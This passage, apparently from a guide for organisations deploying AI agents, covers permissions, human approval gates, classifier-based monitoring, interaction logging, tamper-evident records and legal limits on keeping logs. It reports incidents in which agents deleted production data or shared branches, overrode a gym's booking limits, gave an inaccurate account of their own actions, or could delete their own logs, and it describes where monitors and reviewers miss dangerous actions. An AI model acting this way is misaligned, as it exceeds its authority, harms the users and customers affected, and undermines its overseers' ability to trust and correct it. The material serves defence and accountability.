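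A firm can test each of its rules by asking whether the forbidden tool call would go through if the model made it. If it would, the rule is only an instruction. If the example firm has told its coding agent never to delete customer records, but the agent's database account has permission to delete them, the firm is relying on the model to comply every time.

Permissions can't fully replace instructions, because they are too coarse to express what a user meant. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have wanted it to delete only the copies on their own machine. An account with permission to delete branches can delete the wrong ones, so in such cases it helps more to make mistakes reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay.

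### Asking a person to approve

An approval gate pauses an agent before a risky action until a person agrees. This safeguard depends on the person reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, compared with an earlier figure of 93%.

If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and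 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved, and auto mode allowed only six that the testers had stopped. Asking a person about every command as well would therefore have raised the total only to 943.

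Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code or customers of their own at stake, and someone guarding their own company's database might be more careful. But that would not easily explain such a large gap, and the behaviour of real users is consistent with the findings. By June 2026, 62% of them had used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

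In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Unlike an instruction to the agent, the check can block an action outright, but a fallible model still decides when to block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

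For the example firm, this suggests using permissions to block most dangerous actions and requiring approval only for the few that are both necessary and hard to undo. These might include deleting live data, sending files outside the firm, or making a payment above the agent's limit. Fewer approval requests should help, because the testers' attention declined during a session. But this won't be enough, since even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands.

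The approval request should also be easy to understand. A developer may approve a long line of code without noticing what it deletes, so ordinary software could add a note that the target is the live customer database, with the date of its last backup. It may also be better to ask people to approve plans than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though often this may be because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

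Approval by a second party means that the person who requested an action cannot also approve it. In the scenario with the firewall logs, the malicious employee would have approved the deletion, but a colleague in IT would have had a reason to refuse. The agent must not be able to give the approval itself. Crane suggests confirming destructive actions by text message or email, which works only if the agent cannot read the employee's messages. The safest arrangement is to issue the credential for the action only after the second person agrees, so that an agent that skips the approval step lacks the credential it needs.

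### What the six agencies ask for

On May 1, 2026, six government agencies released guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). They were the Australian Signals Directorate, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the U.S. National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping the task or using simpler software may carry less risk.

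On permissions, the agencies ask for most of the measures described above, including separate identities, short-lived credentials and a fresh check at each request. They add that agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs, and should use only tools from an approved list. A new agent should start with little access and get more only after tests show that it behaves well. When it is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

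The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions qualify, because an agent left to decide could class deleting records as routine. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sorting actions by their likely impact, the probability of harm, and whether they can be reversed. This could keep the number of approval requests low enough for people to read them, although the guidance includes no data on how well reviewers perform.

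It doesn't measure how well the other controls work either, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agents' security are still immature. They also list dozens of practices without ranking them. Some, such as giving each agent its own account, are easy for a firm with 400 staff. Others, such as having each agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, need specialist engineers. The example firm would do well to start with the credentials its coding agent can reach, since the agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases both had access to live data that their tasks did not require.

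The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hard to apply because the task doesn't determine what an agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August in which someone asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, a task that seems low-risk. According to the news report it cites, the agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

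## Recording prompts, responses and actions

After an incident, the firm has to establish what the agent did. The agent's own account can be wrong, as it was in the Replit case, so the firm needs records that ordinary software made at the time. It may also have to show them to someone with no reason to take the firm's word, such as a court or an insurer.

### A refund dispute without system logs

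Air Canada provided very little evidence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled this out, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

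Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The decision mentions no system logs from Air Canada, and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit them. It also submitted no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the $380 each way that Moffatt said an employee had quoted by phone. The tribunal reasoned that Air Canada would have produced evidence of a different fare if it had any. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

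Air Canada would probably have lost the case even with logs, because an employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. But the airline could have used logs to check the screenshot against the full conversation, find where the wrong answer came from, and search for other customers who had received the same answer. If there were several hundred of them, the airline might owe far more than $812.

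### What one record contains

Suppose a developer at the example firm asks the coding agent to repair a failing test. At its fourteenth step, the agent decides to delete some old rows from the test database. A full interaction record of that step could look like this:

| Field | Value | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Person | m.keller, through single sign-on | Identifies who gave the task |
| Agent | code-agent-02 | Separates the agent's actions from Keller's own |
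| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Allows comparison with other logs |
| Session, trace, step | 7f31, c90a, 14 | Puts the steps in order and exposes gaps |
| System prompt | Version 23, hash 51d8 | Identifies the standing instructions in force |
| Prompt | "The invoice test fails in staging. Find out why and fix it", plus the results of steps 1 to 13 | Contains what the user asked for |
| Retrieved documents | invoice.py, version 4e1c; test report of 14:30 | Identifies what else the model read |
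| Model and settings | Provider, exact model version, reasoning effort, output limit | Helps to trace a change in behaviour |
| Response | "Old rows from batch 0611 break the test. I will delete them." | Allows comparison of the stated plan with the action |
| Tool call | Delete batch 0611 from the invoice table in staging | Contains the exact action requested |
| Credential | staging-writer, for the test database only, expires 15:00 | Identifies the authority the agent used |
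| Filter decision | Rule 12 (deletions), rules version 8: hold for approval | Confirms that the filter was running |
| Approval | d.ruiz, 14:33:41, with the text on the approval screen | Identifies who agreed, and to what |
| Result | Success, 14:33:42, 212 rows deleted | Comes from the database, not the agent |
| Previous record | Hash 9be2 | Helps to reveal later changes to the log |

A session covers everything the developer does with the agent in one sitting. The trace number identifies a single task across programs. The gateway, the agent's software and the database tool each attach it to their records, so an investigator can find them all with one search. Without it, the investigator would have to match records by time, which is difficult if five agents were working in the same minute.

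A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Recording the system prompt's hash lets an investigator check that the file labelled "version 23" is the text the model received. The firm must also keep the old versions of the prompt, since a hash can't be turned back into text. It must keep old versions of retrieved documents for the same reason. If a supplier hides an instruction in a contract and later sends a clean replacement, only the first version contains the evidence.

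If an organisation logs a filter's decision only when the filter blocks something, nobody can tell after a harmful action whether the filter allowed it or had stopped working. The log also needs the text shown on the approval screen. A name and a time prove that the approver clicked, but the approver could only have made a sensible decision if the screen identified the affected database.

### Reconstructing the state of the system

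An ordinary database log would record an event, such as somebody deleting 212 rows at 14:33. Leung and colleagues argue that losses from AI also require "state reconstruction", which means establishing what the system consisted of at that moment: its instructions, the context it had retrieved, the model and settings, the tools and credentials it could access, and the controls that were active.

After a break-in, reconstructing the event often explains much of what went wrong, because the intruder's access was itself the fault. An agent may cause a loss with valid credentials and no intruder. In the PocketOS case, an investigator could identify the volume and the token from Railway's log of the deletion request, but not how a coding agent on a routine test task came to have a token that worked in production. Explaining that requires knowing which files the agent had read.

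Running the same prompt again is a poor substitute for a record, because models usually choose their words partly at random and the provider may have updated the model or its filters since the incident. For most purposes, Leung and colleagues therefore ask for an unchangeable record of each run rather than an exact replay. The record includes the model's version, the settings and filter version, the prompt and context, the tool calls, the outputs and what happened as a result. If the dispute is about the model's behaviour, the firm might need the provider to preserve that version of the model, which is a lot to ask.

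An accurate record of an agent's state can still mislead. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and if an attacker planted one of those notes weeks earlier, the log would contain an exact copy of a false instruction. Leung and colleagues want such agents to record where every saved instruction came from and whether a scanner flagged it.

### Seven families of evidence

Leung and colleagues sort the records into seven families. The last column applies them to the PocketOS deletion.

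| Family | Examples | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policy | System prompt, filter settings, permitted tools | The rules against destructive actions, as the agent received them |
| Input and context | Prompts, retrieved documents, saved memory | The test task, the credential error, the file containing the token |
| Model and vendor | Version, settings, vendor's record of changes | The exact versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor |
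| Tools and identity | Tool calls, tokens and their permissions | A token for web domains that could also delete volumes |
| Human decisions | Approvals, overrides, response to the incident | Whether anyone approved the request |
| Output and action | Generated text, payments, changes to code or data | The request to Railway and the missing volume |
| Loss and claim | Timeline, loss calculation, notices to the insurer | The cost of rebuilding bookings, and when the data came back |

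Leung and colleagues call these records claim-grade evidence only if an independent reviewer, such as an insurer's claims adjuster, can use them to answer five questions without relying on the policyholder's memory or account. The questions are what state the AI system was in, what inputs and context shaped its behaviour, what controls and permissions applied, what the system produced or did, and how that caused the loss.

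The fifth question is the easiest for a technical team to neglect, because the answer isn't in the AI logs. If the example firm's coding agent deleted the live order table on a Tuesday morning, the firm could use flawless logs of the agent to prove the deletion. To prove how much it lost, it would also need its sales for the same hours in earlier weeks, the overtime it paid, and the time when orders resumed.

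On a scale from 0 to 3, Leung and colleagues score the evidence at 1 in *Moffatt* and at 2 in both the PocketOS and Replit cases. They based these scores on published accounts, so the scores measure what outsiders could piece together rather than what the companies had on file. The accounts can also be wrong. Crane, for example, was at first wrong about the lost backups, and such an error considerably changes the apparent size of the loss.

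Leung and colleagues have proposed the standard but have not yet tested it against a large set of insurance claims. No one has shown that firms with such records recover more money. Still, the five questions are close to those any adjuster would have to ask, and a firm can try them on an invented incident in an afternoon.

### Where to capture the records

A deployer can capture records in the application, at the gateway, from the provider, or on employees' devices.

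| Capture point | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The user, the documents retrieved, tool results, approvals | Other applications, requests with a stolen key, anything its developers left out |
| Gateway | Prompts and responses from many applications in one format | Requests that bypass it, and what a tool actually did |
| Provider | Requests on the firm's account, including a thief's | Actions on the firm's own systems, and often the user's name |
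| Browser or device | Text that staff paste into websites, approved or not | Private phones, and programs that run on servers |

In the first section's example, the document assistant reads a supplier's contract and creates a calendar entry. A gateway records the passages from the contract because they are part of the prompt, but it may not have the file's name and version. It also records the model's tool call and whatever result the assistant sends back to the model. If the calendar program reported success but saved the wrong date, only the calendar's own log would reveal the error.

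Ziemiecki, in *Close AI Monitoring Blind Spots With OpenAI and Anthropic Add-Ons*, recommends collecting existing records in one searchable place before building anything elaborate. The first questions to answer are simple, such as who used the service, which settings changed and whether anyone created an API key. Ziemiecki writes for Splunk, which sells a product for this purpose, but the advice is still reasonable because an investigator who has to check four separate consoles may find that one has already deleted the records for the relevant week.

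The application is the best place for the example firm to record the document assistant's activity, and the gateway's records can serve as a check. For the chat subscription, the firm depends on the provider's export. For the coding agent, it needs records from the agent's own software and from every system the agent can change.

### What providers record by default

A deployer that keeps the default logging settings will often have fewer records than it expects. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service for running models from several companies, doesn't log prompts and responses until the customer turns logging on. Even then, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it logs only calls made through one of the service's addresses, so an application that uses another address leaves no such log. Bedrock records the account or role that made each call. When a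 whole application shares one role, the log includes the employee's name and the trace number only if the application attaches them as tags.

Anthropic's business customers can retrieve activity records, chats and transcripts of agent sessions through its Compliance API. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* states that only the Primary Owner can enable it for organisations on the Enterprise plan. The activity feed does not include events from before the API was enabled. A firm that enables the API the day after an incident will therefore have no activity records of the incident, though it may still be able to retrieve the chats.

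The Compliance API also leaves out a good deal. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists, among other things:

- prompts and responses from applications that use an API key
- Claude Code sessions that use an API key, run through another company's cloud, or run in Claude Code's own cloud service
- the system prompt of sessions on employees' machines
- the definitions of the tools that the model could use
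- the model's written reasoning, and images

If the example firm built its document assistant on Claude with an ordinary API key, the export would contain none of the assistant's conversations. Whether it would contain the coding agent's conversations depends on how the developer signed in. The export also omits the system prompt and tool definitions, which an investigator needs to reconstruct the state of the system, so the firm has to save those itself.

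Enterprise owners can download a simpler audit log as a spreadsheet file. It covers the past 180 days. Anthropic notes that it identifies chats and projects but leaves out their titles and contents. Someone could use it to prove that an employee started a chat at 10:15, but not that the employee pasted in a client list.

OpenAI issues compliance logs for ChatGPT Enterprise as files that cannot be changed afterwards, each covering a set period, according to an update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, documentation for a product that copies the logs, lists separate logs for conversation messages, sign-ins, administrative changes, custom agents and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, so if the example firm's download job fails and nobody notices for six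 weeks, the logs from the first 12 days are permanently lost.

One of the main interfaces to OpenAI's API stores each response for at least 30 days by default. If a firm has zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't store this copy, even if the application requests storage. That may well be the right choice for confidential work, but it leaves the firm's own log as the only one, so the firm should test that log before switching to zero data retention.

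Claude Code, a coding agent, can send a stream of events to a collector that the deployer runs. Niemi, of the log-software company Elastic, describes five kinds of event: model requests, tool results, decisions to allow a tool, user prompts and errors. Each event includes the user's identity, a session number and its position in the sequence. The stream is off by default. Even when enabled, it omits the prompts and the details of tool calls by default. With these settings, if an agent deleted a database, the firm could learn that a tool ran successfully for two seconds, but not which command it ran.

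Coralogix, another seller of monitoring software, lists four settings on the developer's machine that add the missing text. It says they are off to limit log volume and the exposure of sensitive strings. Both reasons are fair, and a prompt may well contain a password. But a developer could forget to enable the settings, or an agent that can edit the machine's configuration might change them. The developer's firm would do better to manage them centrally and check that complete events are arriving.

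### A common format

One tool may call a field "user" where another calls it "actor", so a search for either name misses the other tool's records. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has been writing conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation. The spans of one task form a trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, with fields such as `gen_ai.request.model` and others for the messages sent to the model. OpenTelemetry also defines span types for agents.

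Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that ordinary monitoring had formats for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. It also notes that deployers must turn on a setting to capture prompts and responses. A deployer can therefore follow the convention correctly and still have no text from any conversation.

The conventions were still marked as in development on August 21, 2026, with no official release, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also tells makers of existing tools not to switch their users to a newer version by default, so two tools in one firm can follow different versions for years. The conventions are still worth adopting, because translating between two versions of them is easier than translating between unrelated formats, but each record should include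 the version it follows.

### Records that only the vendor holds

The provider has some evidence that never reaches the deployer, such as exactly which version of the model answered and what its internal safety filters decided. OpenAI keeps misuse logs for 30 days to enforce its own policies, and a deployer shouldn't count on them for its insurance claim.

Leung and colleagues suggest four contract terms for deployments that depend on vendor records. The vendor should disclose the model version, keep request logs for an agreed period, cooperate after an incident, and hand over the relevant records. They treat the lack of such terms as a weakness in the firm's controls as well as its evidence, because the firm has not limited the deployment in a way that supports reconstructing an incident.

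The terms matter to the insurer too. After paying a claim, an insurer can often pursue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. If PocketOS had been insured, its insurer would have needed records from Railway or Cursor, and a contract that left them liable, to recover money from either company. A low cap on the vendor's liability, or a right to withhold records, reduces what the insurer can recover. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to reflect this in their prices over time, but give no data on whether any do.

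A firm with 400 staff is unlikely to get a large provider to rewrite its standard contract, but it has a better chance with a smaller supplier, such as the maker of a customer-service chatbot. With a large provider, the firm can still choose the product and settings that give the best export, record the version name returned with each response, and ask the provider in writing to preserve records as soon as it discovers an incident. If the provider keeps records for only 30 days, a firm that discovers the problem after three weeks has about nine days to make that request.

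When a firm uses AI inside office software, the vendor holds most of the evidence. Leung and colleagues expect such firms to know which audit functions the vendor offers, enable them, and check again when the vendor changes the product. They don't expect these firms to build their own logging systems.

Deployers may come to store some monitoring data themselves. OpenAI requires customers that combine zero retention with its new private safety monitoring to provide storage that they control. Anthropic's *Covered Models* announces a similar option for its most capable models, to be phased in from autumn 2026. Before relying on that data as evidence, a deployer would need to check that it can read the data and is allowed to keep a copy.

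### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence of a mistake without intending to deceive. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the agent cleans up firewall logs because an employee asks it to. An agent told to free up disk space could delete its own log along with other old files.

The agent therefore shouldn't write the log. The gateway can record prompts and responses, and the software that runs tool calls can record each call and its result. Both send their records to append-only storage under a separate account, using a credential that lets them add records but not change or delete them. Somebody must still be able to delete records when their retention period ends, but it shouldn't be the person who runs the agents.

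The hash in the last row of the example record helps the firm detect altered records. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. A person with full control of the storage could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the firm should copy the newest hash each day to a system that this person can't edit.

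Hashes can't reveal an action that no program recorded. If the log of a run skips from step 13 to step 15, the numbering shows that a step is missing, but if no program logged the run at all, there is no numbering to check. An organisation can find such runs by comparing the number of requests in the log with the number on the provider's bill.

An intruder may switch the logging off. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a detection rule published on detection.fyi, describes how one command can delete Bedrock's logging configuration and another can redirect the logs to storage that the intruder controls. Either change should trigger an immediate alert. Few staff and no agents should have permission to make these changes.

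Records can also go missing while the firm copies them from a provider. Anthropic warns that an event that enters its feed late will not appear in a later time window, so a program that collects one hour at a time can miss it. The program can catch late events by overlapping the windows by a few minutes and removing duplicates by their identifiers. Anthropic also advises customers to store the source, query, time and hash with every exported record, and to note how many records each export contained. An outsider can then check that the copy is complete.

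A firm can still choose which records to keep. Leung and colleagues concede that if insurers reward good evidence, policyholders will have a reason to keep only the records that favour them. They suggest outside audits or independent checks by the insurer. A recording policy written before the incident would also help, because an adjuster could check the records against it.

### How much storage it takes

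Storage space is rarely a good reason to record less. The example firm has 10,000 exchanges a day. At 8 kilobytes each, enough for roughly 1,300 words, they take up 80 megabytes a day, or about 29 gigabytes a year. Agent runs are larger because they include files and the results of many tool calls. If the firm has 500 runs a day at 2 megabytes each, they add 1 gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year. The yearly total of 394 gigabytes would fit on an ordinary laptop.

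These figures assume that the firm stores each piece of text once. An agent's software often sends the whole transcript to the model again at every step, so a log of complete requests, such as Bedrock's, contains the early steps many times over. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds 50 kilobytes. The final transcript is 2 megabytes, but the 40 requests total 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) kilobytes, or 41 megabytes. At 500 runs a day, that is about 7.5 terabytes a year instead of 365 gigabytes. The firm can avoid most of this duplication by storing only what is new at each step and referring to the rest by its hash. Even 7.5 terabytes would fit on one large hard drive, so legal limits on keeping these records are tighter than storage limits.

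## Legal limits on keeping the records

A full archive of prompts is itself a hazard. Employees ask a chat assistant about a diagnosis, complain about a manager, or paste in a password along with an error message. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) lists health concerns, legal worries and emotional support among the things people bring to chatbots. An intruder who broke into the example firm's archive after three years could take almost 11 million interactions. A court can also order the firm to hand over relevant records to an opponent in a lawsuit. Both risks are a good reason to record as little as possible, because the firm can't lose or be made to hand over text it never kept.

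The usual technical measures only partly meet this objection. Encryption protects the archive from a thief who lacks the key, but the firm would have to decrypt the records for a court. Redaction software is good at finding card numbers and API keys because they have a fixed pattern, but it is much worse at finding a remark about a colleague's drinking. A firm that kept no records would be in Air Canada's position, with no evidence to set against a customer's screenshot. The remaining option is to keep some records longer than others and limit who can read them, which European law also pushes firms to do.

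### What European data-protection law requires

Suppose the example firm has staff in both the European Union and the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log entry that the firm can connect to a person, even if the entry contains a code instead of a name.

Under Article 5, the firm must decide why it keeps the prompts and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If it told staff that it logs prompts to investigate incidents, a manager can't search them to find out who is applying for other jobs. The firm may collect only the data it needs for the stated purpose, and must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them for that purpose. Article 17 lets people ask the firm to erase their data. The firm can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for a legal claim.

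The firm also needs a legal basis for keeping the log. Consent is a weak basis at work, since employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Leung and colleagues suggest relying on the firm's legitimate interest in bringing or defending legal claims, under Article 6(1)(f), and on Article 9(2)(f) for sensitive data such as health details. Under Article 6(1)(f), the firm must weigh its interest against the privacy of the people in the log and write down the result. The argument is strong for the transcript of an agent that deleted a customer's files, but much weaker for an ordinary chat that will probably never matter to anyone. Leung and colleagues don't claim to have resolved the conflict legally.

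These duties may change. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend the data-protection rules.

### Telling and consulting staff

In the EU, the firm has to tell employees what it logs, why, and for how long. Logging every prompt is systematic monitoring of staff, so the firm will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and safeguards. National employment law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council elected by employees has a say in introducing any technical system that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A firm that switches on full logging there without the council's agreement may have to switch it off.

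American federal law generally lets an employer monitor its own systems if it has a business reason or the employee's consent. Some states add requirements. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger businesses rights to see and delete their data, with exceptions. The firm could have separate American and European policies, but applying the European rules to everyone is simpler and leaves fewer records that an American court could demand.

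### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The rules above limit how long a firm may keep records, but the EU's AI Act also sets a minimum period for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep these systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change this period. An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

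The Act's high-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and certain regulated products under Annex I. The example firm's document assistant and coding agent are probably not high-risk. However, Annex III also covers systems that evaluate workers' performance, so the firm could create a high-risk system by having a model rate employees from the prompt log.

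The obligation was due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation left Article 26 itself unchanged.

The rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private firm that installs an applicant-ranking tool in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to keep logs for six months under the Act, though the GDPR applies to the tool throughout.

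### When a court stops the deletion

In the United States, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records. If it loses them, a court can penalise it under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

A court can also order much broader preservation, as it did in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, explains that the order covered chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled them to have erased. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*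 (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of September 26, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts connected with a list of websites. Both sides' duties under Rule 37(e) remained.

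The publishers then obtained some of the logs. OpenAI had offered to search for and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce all 20 million chats in a sample. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), three safeguards satisfied Wang: the sample was limited to 20 million of tens of billions of logs, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs in March 2026.

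OpenAI is an unusual defendant because the case concerns what its model produced for the public. The Times was closer to an ordinary deployer when OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, the newspaper's in-house AI tool. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused the request, finding the logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case. The example firm could make the same argument if an opponent demanded every employee's chats in a dispute about an unpaid invoice. That argument would be unlikely to succeed if the firm's agent had deleted the opponent's data, because the agent's logs would be the main evidence.

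Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build a way to pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. If the firm's software can only switch deletion on or off for everyone, a dispute with one customer would force the firm to keep the private chats of all 400 employees.

### Conversations about legal advice

American law protects some communications from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers certain materials prepared for litigation. In 2026, courts began to decide whether either applies to conversations with a language model.

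In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner had used the public version to write reports on his possible defence, without being told to by his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. The judge held that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the conversations and disclose them to others. Sending the reports to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. If he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic.

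On the same day, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI-assisted work of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the court's reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose the work to an opponent. The National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that the most important case will involve a company with a lawyer and a business AI product.

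A business contract would help with confidentiality, but it may not be enough. Rakoff wrote that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer "alone disposes of" the privilege claim. The only exception he suggested was that the result might differ if a lawyer had directed the use. The example firm should therefore assume that a court could read an employee's chat with a model about whether the firm broke a contract. Staff should take such questions to the firm's lawyers, who can decide whether to use a model.

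Courts have also started to regulate how litigants use AI tools. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that parties may put confidential case material into an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from training on it and gives the parties deletion rights. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells software for handling litigation documents.

Deleting too many records can also cause legal problems. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), by Minerva26, which sells a service for litigators, reports a ruling that an expert witness's side had to disclose the prompts her team used to choose documents for her, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. If the firm uses a model to prepare expert evidence, it should exempt those prompts from routine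 deletion.

### Designing the retention rules

Leung and colleagues propose four rules for reconciling evidence with privacy:

- Keep only the records needed to reconstruct a loss from the particular use of AI.
- Tie retention periods to the deadlines for notifying insurers and bringing lawsuits.
- Replace names with codes, and store the key to the codes under separate access control.
- Document the legal basis when designing the system.

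They treat lawful retention as part of both a system's control boundary and its evidence, because a firm can't rely on records to support an insurance claim if it can't lawfully keep them.

A firm could use the deadlines for legal claims to justify keeping a very large archive. In England, for example, a party generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, but keeping every chat that long would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The firm can reserve the longer periods for exchanges that already look likely to matter in a dispute.

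Leung and colleagues allow names to be hashed, but with only 400 employees, anyone who has the staff list can hash every name and match the results within a second. Random codes prevent this if a thief can't get the key that links them to names. They don't anonymise the text, though, so an employee who writes about "my team in Leeds" and a knee operation may still be easy to identify.

Leung and colleagues do not give retention periods in months. The schedule below is an illustration for the example firm, whose lawyers would have to check it against local law and the firm's insurance policy.

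| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: coded user, time, application, model version, tools used, filter decisions, hash of the text | 24 months | Covers a policy year and claims that arrive in the next |
| Full text of ordinary exchanges | 90 days | Gives people time to notice and report a problem |
| Full text of agent runs that changed live data | 12 months | Some damage comes to light only at the yearly accounts |
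| Flagged cases: complaints, incidents, likely claims | Until the case closes or the deadline to sue passes, whichever is later, with a yearly review | The firm may need them as evidence |
| Key to the user codes | 24 months after a person's last entry, longer for flagged cases | Without it, the firm can't tell who was involved |

At 10,000 exchanges a day, the firm would hold the full text of at most 900,000 ordinary exchanges at a time, about 8% of what it would have after three years without deletion. If 50 agent runs a day change live data, it would also hold records of 18,250 such runs. Flagging 20 cases a month and keeping each for six years would add only 1,440 cases. If the firm adopted a high-risk system, it would have to keep that system's logs for at least six months once the AI Act's duty applied.

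This schedule works poorly for problems that nobody reports within 90 days. If a customer complains in September about an answer from March, the firm can still tell from its metadata which model version answered, but it will no longer have the text of the answer. In *Moffatt*, about 15 months passed between the chat and the decision, so under this schedule Air Canada would have needed to flag the conversation when the customer first complained. A firm whose customers tend to complain late should choose a longer period for its customer chatbot, but not for its staff assistant.

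The firm can delete the text early without breaking the chain of hashes that protects the log, as long as each chained record contains the text's hash and the text itself is stored elsewhere. If the customer later produces an exact copy of the conversation, the firm can hash the copy and check that it matches the recorded hash. To meet the 90-day limit, the firm also has to delete the text from backups, search indexes and any monitoring software that received a copy.

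### Who may read the text

Most people who work with the log don't need the conversations. The firm's security analysts can see from metadata that one user made 600 requests overnight, and its finance team can see what each application costs. Line managers should not have access to the conversations or the key.

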